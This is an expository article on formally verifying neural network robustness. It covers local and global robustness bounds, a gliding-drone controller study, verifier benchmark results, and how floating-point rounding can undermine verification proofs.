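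The success rates partly support this reading. The adversarial network passes at 23.9% of points with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, and at 92.5% with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, although the ratio of δ to ε is 10 in both cases. If steep slopes caused the failures, success would depend mainly on that ratio. An error already present at x̂ would explain why δ matters so much more than ε. However, a rate of 0% would still be strange for a network that errs in both directions, because a one-sided check should pass wherever the network's command is well above the recorded one.

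The paper calls the benefit of adversarial training marginal. In the three cells where verification finished for both networks and at least one scored below 100%, the gain is between 1.2 and 6.9 points. Adversarial training may make a clearer difference to how hard the network is to verify, because at ε = 0.01 verification timed out for the ordinary network in three cells where it finished for the adversarially trained one. In a separate analysis of the whole flight, the adversarially trained network brought the drone within 2 units of its planned path after 20 simulated seconds for every starting height in a given range, and the ordinary network did not. The researchers caution that this may be partly because one network imitated the controller better.

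### Larger regression networks

Verifiers now handle much larger regression networks than the drone's, at least when few inputs vary. The three Collins networks for predicting remaining useful life have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. In the 2026 competition, seven tools solved all 62 problems on these networks, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Some of the problems concern monotonicity or fixed output ranges, so these results don't measure success on standard robustness alone. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) treats stability and monotonicity of a remaining-useful-life estimator as formal requirements, and makes global properties manageable by reducing them to a representative set.

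For the networks that predict how to run a power grid, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 problems, 62 of them with a proof. SuperSimple proved only 17 without splitting into cases. Another benchmark combines an image generator with a network that estimates the distance to a car in the generated image. The estimate must stay close to the distance the user requested, so the bound is around that distance rather than around f(x̂). These networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the two best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems.

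The software has also removed some of the obstacles in the drone study. A single VNN-LIB 2.0 query can describe several networks, or several uses of one network, and Fukuda and colleagues built a verifier specifically for bounds on pairs of inputs.

Images with many varying pixels remain difficult. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 classification problems that the organisers chose to cover a range of difficulty, including some it had failed to solve before. But the networks that Casadio and colleagues used had 30 ReLUs, which is tiny by current standards. Researchers could now repeat their comparison on larger networks, using matching tolerances for the SR and LR penalties and recording how widely the scores vary.

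## What a proof guarantees and what it leaves open

A proof of SR(ε, δ, x̂) covers every input in the ε-ball, whether the perturbation comes from sensor noise or from an attacker who knows the network's weights. It also implies that the outputs for any two inputs in the ball differ by at most 2δ, by the triangle inequality, because each is within δ of f(x̂). No smaller bound holds in general. In the worked example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the first output is 1.4 at (1.1, 0.1) and 0.6 at (0.9, −0.1), a difference of 0.8, which equals 2δ.

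With two further numbers, the proof also limits the network's error. Let g(x) be the right answer for input x. Suppose the network is wrong by e at x̂, and the right answer moves by at most γ from its value at x̂ anywhere in the ball. Then

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ + ‖f(x̂) − g(x̂)‖ + ‖g(x̂) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ + e + γ

If a network estimates remaining life with δ = 6, e = 3 and γ = 12 flights, its error in the ball never exceeds 21 flights. The proof establishes only δ. Finding e requires the right answer at x̂, and finding γ requires an understanding of how the component wears out. In operation, the right answer at x̂ is usually unknown, because the network is there to estimate it.

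### A stable answer can be wrong

The bound on the error is of little use when e is large. A constant network is robust for every ε and δ, and if a network predicts 95 flights for a part with 20 left, its estimate may stay between 90 and 100 throughout the ball. Repeating the measurement would not reveal the error, because every noisy reading would give nearly the same wrong estimate.

Casadio and colleagues trained the clothing network with the Lipschitz penalty. It had standard robustness at 100% of the test images, but for only 34% of them did it assign the correct class to every point in the ball around the image.

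Even when the property concerns the decision itself, it can hold for many inputs that the network misclassifies. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports results for a network that sorts particle-physics measurements into two classes. Under exact arithmetic, a certifier could guarantee an unchanged class for 82.9% of the 500,000 test inputs. Of all test inputs, 62.7% were guaranteed and correctly classified, while 20.2% were guaranteed but misclassified. A robustness rate should therefore be reported with the share of inputs that are both robust and correctly classified, because separate rates for robustness and accuracy don't show how much the two groups overlap.

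### Changes that leave the ball

A proof does not limit the output just outside the ball. The ramp from the section on rates of change is 0 up to x = 0.5 and 1 from x = 0.51 onward. At x̂ = 0 it has standard robustness with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the strictest possible tolerance. But at x = 0.51, only 0.01 beyond the edge of the ball, the output has changed by 1.

Many realistic changes move an input outside the ball. If a white shape on a black background moves one pixel to the right, the pixels along its edges switch between 0 and 1, so the L∞ distance is 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.15 also moves the image outside a ball with ε = 0.1. A person would see the same object in both cases. Casadio and colleagues list translation, rotation and scaling, along with noise, as changes that can preserve the label, but an L∞ ball suits only noise. To include the one-pixel shift, ε would have to be 1,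 and the ball would then contain every valid image.

It is better to describe the realistic change directly. For brightness, the inputs could be

x = x̂ + t·(1, …, 1), with t between −0.15 and 0.15

An extra linear layer can compute the image x from the brightness change t, so a verifier has one varying input instead of 784 and can bound the output change as before. The proof covers only uniform brightening and darkening. To cover brightness and noise together, the input set must include images with both changes.

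### Controllers that act repeatedly

Standard robustness limits the response to a single input, but a controller's output affects its next input. Suppose a controller should hold a vehicle at position 0, and each command moves the vehicle by the commanded amount. The command at 0 is 0, and standard robustness holds there with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. While the vehicle is within 0.5 of position 0, each command is then at most 0.1 in size, but it may point away from 0. If a gust moves the vehicle to 0.01 and each command pushes it another 0.1 outwards, it reaches 0.51 after five commands, where the proof no longer limits the controller's output.

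The researchers wanted to prove that a gliding drone would eventually stay close to its planned path from any starting state. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* reports that they could not check this directly because the verifier Marabou cannot handle the differential equations that describe the flight, and CORA, which can, works only over a limited time. They therefore used Marabou to check the network's commands and CORA to compute a region containing every state the drone could reach in 20 seconds.

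*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* reports that both the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one passed the local robustness check at more than 98% of the data points, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.1. The results were much less reassuring for a second check, whether a network always commands the drone to pitch down when it is more than some distance above the path. The ordinary network passed only for distances of at least 46, and the adversarially trained one for distances of at least 30. For pitching up from below the path, both passed only for distances of at least 42. The paper calls such a wide region useless in real applications.

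In the analysis of the whole flight, only the starting height varied, between 1.43 and 4.29, while the other five quantities describing the drone had fixed starting values. With larger starting sets, the computed region grew so fast that the program crashed. Even after the researchers simplified the equations and divided the starting heights into smaller ranges, some computations took more than eight hours.

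### What proofs at a finite set of inputs cover

Researchers usually try to prove the property around each input in a test set and report the share of inputs for which they succeed. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says that, ideally, we would understand robustness in all "relevant" balls. It notes that most verifiers analyze the balls one at a time, even when the inputs are similar, and studies how to verify groups of balls together.

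An existing proof applies to a new input only if the input lies in a ball that the proof covers. Suppose its distance from x̂ is r < ε. All inputs within ε − r of it also lie in the original ball, where any two outputs differ by at most 2δ. The new input therefore has standard robustness with input bound ε − r and tolerance 2δ. Few new photographs will lie in such a ball, since even a slight movement of the camera can change some pixel by more than 0.1.

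If a network has few inputs, L∞ balls can cover its whole input space. When every input runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, each ball is a box with sides of length 0.2, so five boxes along each input dimension are enough.

| Number of inputs | Boxes needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 784 | a number with 548 digits |

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so covering their whole input space with boxes would be a large but manageable job, but for images it is impossible. Most of the boxes would contain only meaningless noise, but nobody has a mathematical description of the images that matter, so nobody can select just the boxes that contain them.

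Proofs at individual inputs can support a statistical claim. If someone draws 200 inputs at random from the inputs the network will receive and proves the property at every one, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it holds for at least 98.5% of such inputs. This conclusion no longer applies if the distribution of inputs changes, for instance because of a new camera, or if an attacker can choose x̂ as well as the perturbation.

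Another option is to check each input as it arrives. This requires a fast check, such as comparing the gap between the top two scores with a Lipschitz bound. Murray reports that such checks take a few milliseconds per input on a laptop.

### Every pair of inputs

Global standard robustness removes the fixed reference input. On a set of inputs Ω, called the domain, it requires that

for all x and x′ in Ω, if |x − x′| ≤ ε then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ

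Global standard robustness means standard robustness around every input in Ω, with each ball restricted to Ω. The 1-Lipschitz networks described earlier have this property by design, with δ = ε in L2. The boxes in the table offer another way to prove the property. Two inputs within 0.2 of each other lie in the same box or in two boxes that share at least a corner. If every box has a proof with tolerance δ, each output is within 2δ of the output at that corner. Global standard robustness therefore holds with an input bound of 0.2 and a tolerance of 4δ.

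A counterexample to standard robustness is a single input, because its output is compared with f(x̂), which is a known constant. The global property compares the outputs of two inputs, so a counterexample to it must be a pair. Computer scientists call a condition that compares several runs of a program a hyperproperty.

For standard robustness, Wurm uses two copies of the network, one with its input fixed at x̂. A verifier can let that input vary too, and so check the bound for pairs of inputs rather than only around x̂. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) compares pairs of inputs in the same way and calls this self-composition.

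### What the global bound implies over longer distances

A limit on nearby pairs also limits distant ones if the domain is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose x and x′ are a distance D apart. Divide the line between them into equal steps, using D/ε steps rounded up to a whole number. Each step is then no longer than ε, so it changes the output by at most δ. Adding up the steps gives

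‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ·⌈D/ε⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The rounding adds less than one step, so the bound is always below δD/ε + δ. Over long distances, global standard robustness therefore works much like a limit of δ/ε on the rate of change, but it still allows sudden changes of up to δ over short ones.

The need to separate classes puts a lower limit on a classifier's δ. If the probability of a 7 must be 0.95 for one image and 0.05 for another, it has to fall by 0.9 along the line between them.

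| L∞ distance between the images | Steps with ε = 0.1 | δ must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.30 |

Valid images are at most 1 apart under L∞, so a global tolerance below 0.09 would rule out such a classifier altogether. The closest pair of images that need very different outputs determines how small δ can be. Anyone setting a global tolerance can find this limit from the training data before verification.

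The line between two images consists of blends of the two, such as a half-transparent coat over a half-transparent sandal. The global property restricts the network's output on these blends too, even if nobody ever submits one.

### Why a global unchanged decision is nearly impossible

If every pair of inputs within ε of each other must receive the same class, then all inputs in a convex domain must receive the same class, however small ε is. A chain of small steps connects any two of them, like the series of images that leads from a clear 7 to a clear 9. Classes can differ if the domain has gaps wider than ε. For example, if such a gap separates a machine's two operating modes, each mode can have its own class.

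Researchers therefore weaken the requirement by adding a confidence threshold. In the original version, if the network classifies an input with confidence above the threshold, it must assign the same class to every input within ε. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) found that even networks that seem secure can fail this requirement. They require the classes to match only when the network is confident about both inputs, which suits systems that send uncertain cases to a person.

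Both versions let the class change, provided a zone of low confidence separates the classes. On a convex domain, inputs that the network confidently assigns to different classes must be more than 2ε apart under the original version, since otherwise their midpoint would have to be assigned to both classes. Under the newer version, they must be more than ε apart.

A global bound on the probabilities can imply the newer version. Suppose the network gives one class a probability above the threshold κ at x, and another class a probability above κ at x′. The first class then has a probability below 1 − κ at x′, so its probability changes by more than 2κ − 1. Global standard robustness in L∞ rules this out if δ is at most 2κ − 1, which is 0.6 for a threshold of 80%. For the original version, δ has to be at most κ − 0.5, or 0.3 for the same threshold.

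### Verifying pairs of inputs

Analysing the two copies of the network separately gives very loose bounds. For example, a single ReLU might have an input between 1 and 2 in each copy, with the two inputs at most 0.1 apart. Separate bounds show only that both outputs are between 1 and 2, so the outputs could differ by as much as 1. A verifier that also tracks the difference between the copies gets the exact bound, 0.1.

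Athavale and colleagues track the two runs and their difference together through every layer. The earlier verifier for confidence-based global robustness handled up to 15 ReLUs, while their verifier handles a network with 500 ReLUs and another with six layers of 50. The inputs have up to 561 entries. Two of their test networks are in use, one to classify particles at CERN and the other to recognise a person's activity from a wearable device.

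Fukuda and colleagues verify bounds on numerical outputs. They take their definition, global standard robustness for one output at a time, from the paper with the cruise-control example. They build on RaVeN, a verifier that bounds the difference between the two runs at each ReLU. If a ReLU's input is 0.3 higher in the second run than in the first, its output is between 0 and 0.3 higher, and if the input is 0.3 lower, the output is between 0 and 0.3 lower. When RaVeN can't determine which run has the higher input, its bound has to cover both cases, which makes it looser.

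The verifier SABRE splits the problem into these two cases and bounds each separately. It starts with the ReLU whose split it estimates will tighten the final bound most. Knowing the sign does not determine the exact change in the ReLU's output, so SABRE can run out of useful splits and fail to prove a true property.

The researchers tested it on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. They ran RaVeN first, then SABRE on the remaining problems.

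| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Also solved by SABRE | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 121 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 71 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 158 | 10 | 23 | 125 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 75 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 498 |

SABRE nearly tripled the number of solved problems, but 61% remained unsolved. Two versions that split on whether a ReLU is on or off in one of the runs solved only 93 and 98 further problems. On the photographs, however, they solved 28 and 31, compared with 23 for SABRE.

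In the image problems, "global" robustness covers only a small box around one image. For the digits and photographs, each pixel may differ from that image by at most 2/256 to 12/256, and the two inputs in a pair may differ from each other by at most 1/256 to 3/256. With the largest values, a proof of the pair bound δ implies, by the step argument, standard robustness around the image with ε = 12/256 and a tolerance of 4δ. These results are therefore much closer to a local proof than to one about all images. The ACAS Xu problems are broader in scope, because their domains are operating ranges from the original benchmark.

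### Rounding in the deployed program

Most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits, and round after almost every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because the format can't store 16,777,217 exactly. The answer is 1 with 64 bits, or with 32 bits if the computer subtracts before it adds. Processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, so the same input can give slightly different outputs.

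Rounding can break properties that clearly hold for real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of softsign, x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. On real numbers, softsign never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

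Researchers have known for years that such errors can invalidate proofs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows how to find inputs for which two verifiers gave false guarantees. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove more generally that a verifier can correctly bound the function on real numbers and still fail to bound the deployed program. They tested well-known verifiers on networks built to behave differently in different computing environments, and every verifier missed the altered behaviour of at least some of these networks. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would still be about the real-number function.

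These networks show what an attacker who supplies the network could do, not how far ordinary networks drift. Szász and colleagues don't offer a sound verifier, but they expect that one will need strong assumptions about the environment, ideally that it always performs the operations in the same known order.

### Allowing for rounding in the tolerance

Standard robustness can account for a known rounding error by adjusting the tolerance. Suppose rounding moves the output by at most ρ at every input in the ball, and the real-number network satisfies the property with tolerance δ. The deployed output at x is within ρ of f(x), which is within δ of f(x̂), which is within ρ of the deployed output at x̂. The deployed program therefore satisfies the property with tolerance δ + 2ρ. To guarantee a tolerance of δ after deployment, the proof for the real-number network must establish a tolerance of δ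 − 2ρ.

In the cruise-control example, the total error was at most 0.1298 and the safe limit was 0.14, which leaves a margin of 0.0102. If the measured error of 0.0730 comes from the deployed program, the safety argument still works as long as 2ρ is no larger than that margin, so ρ can be up to 0.0051. A requirement that the decision stay the same has no tolerance to absorb rounding, so if the top score barely leads at some input in the ball, a tiny rounding error can change the class there.

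Finding a ρ that is valid for the whole ball is the difficult part. Murray does this for ReLU networks without convolutions. Each layer can amplify the rounding error it receives and adds some of its own, so the method calculates a limit on the accumulated error layer by layer. The limit holds for any order of addition, provided the computer uses the assumed number format and rounding rule. This removes one of the problems Szász and colleagues raise.

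Murray applies the limit to classifiers. A deployed program has no Lipschitz constant, because its rounding errors do not shrink as two inputs move closer together. The check therefore uses the constant of the real-number network and subtracts the rounding errors separately. For every rival class, it requires

lead at x̂ − Lε − (rounding error at x̂ + largest rounding error in the ball) > 0

where L limits the rate of change of the difference between the two scores.

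For networks with ordinary weights, the rounding errors were tiny, and Murray found false guarantees from an earlier certifier only for L2 perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search around test images at the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, found none. When Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, the search refuted up to 7.9% of the guarantees at those radii, although the networks stayed almost as accurate as before. The new check rejected every false guarantee Murray had found.

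The table shows how many test inputs receive a guarantee. "With measurement" means the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

| Data | Rounding ignored (%) | Rounding included (%) | With measurement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Clothing | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
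| Particle physics | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

The photographs lose the most because their inputs are large compared with the perturbation, and the limit on rounding errors grows with the size of the input. The size of the network doesn't explain the loss, since a network with the same architecture loses only 1.2 points on the characters with 62 classes. In 16-bit arithmetic the check certifies nothing on any of the data sets. Brau and colleagues point out that *LipNeXt* trains its large 1-Lipschitz networks in reduced precision to save computation, so whether their Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole system.

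The program that issues the guarantee can also contain mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in earlier certification programs, which they describe in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against its specification. Their proof, however, assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, without rounding. Murray's newer method covers rounding in the network, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked its mathematics, but the certifier that implements it is a Python program that has not been proved correct.

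A more direct approach is to verify the network's code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, so they are not yet practical for whole networks.

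Engineers can also remove the variation between runs by fixing the order of operations. According to *TAO* (2025), some systems do this with special software libraries or by recording how each number was rounded, but this makes them considerably slower and takes considerable engineering work. The outputs become repeatable but still contain rounding error, so a proof about real numbers still needs the allowance of 2ρ.
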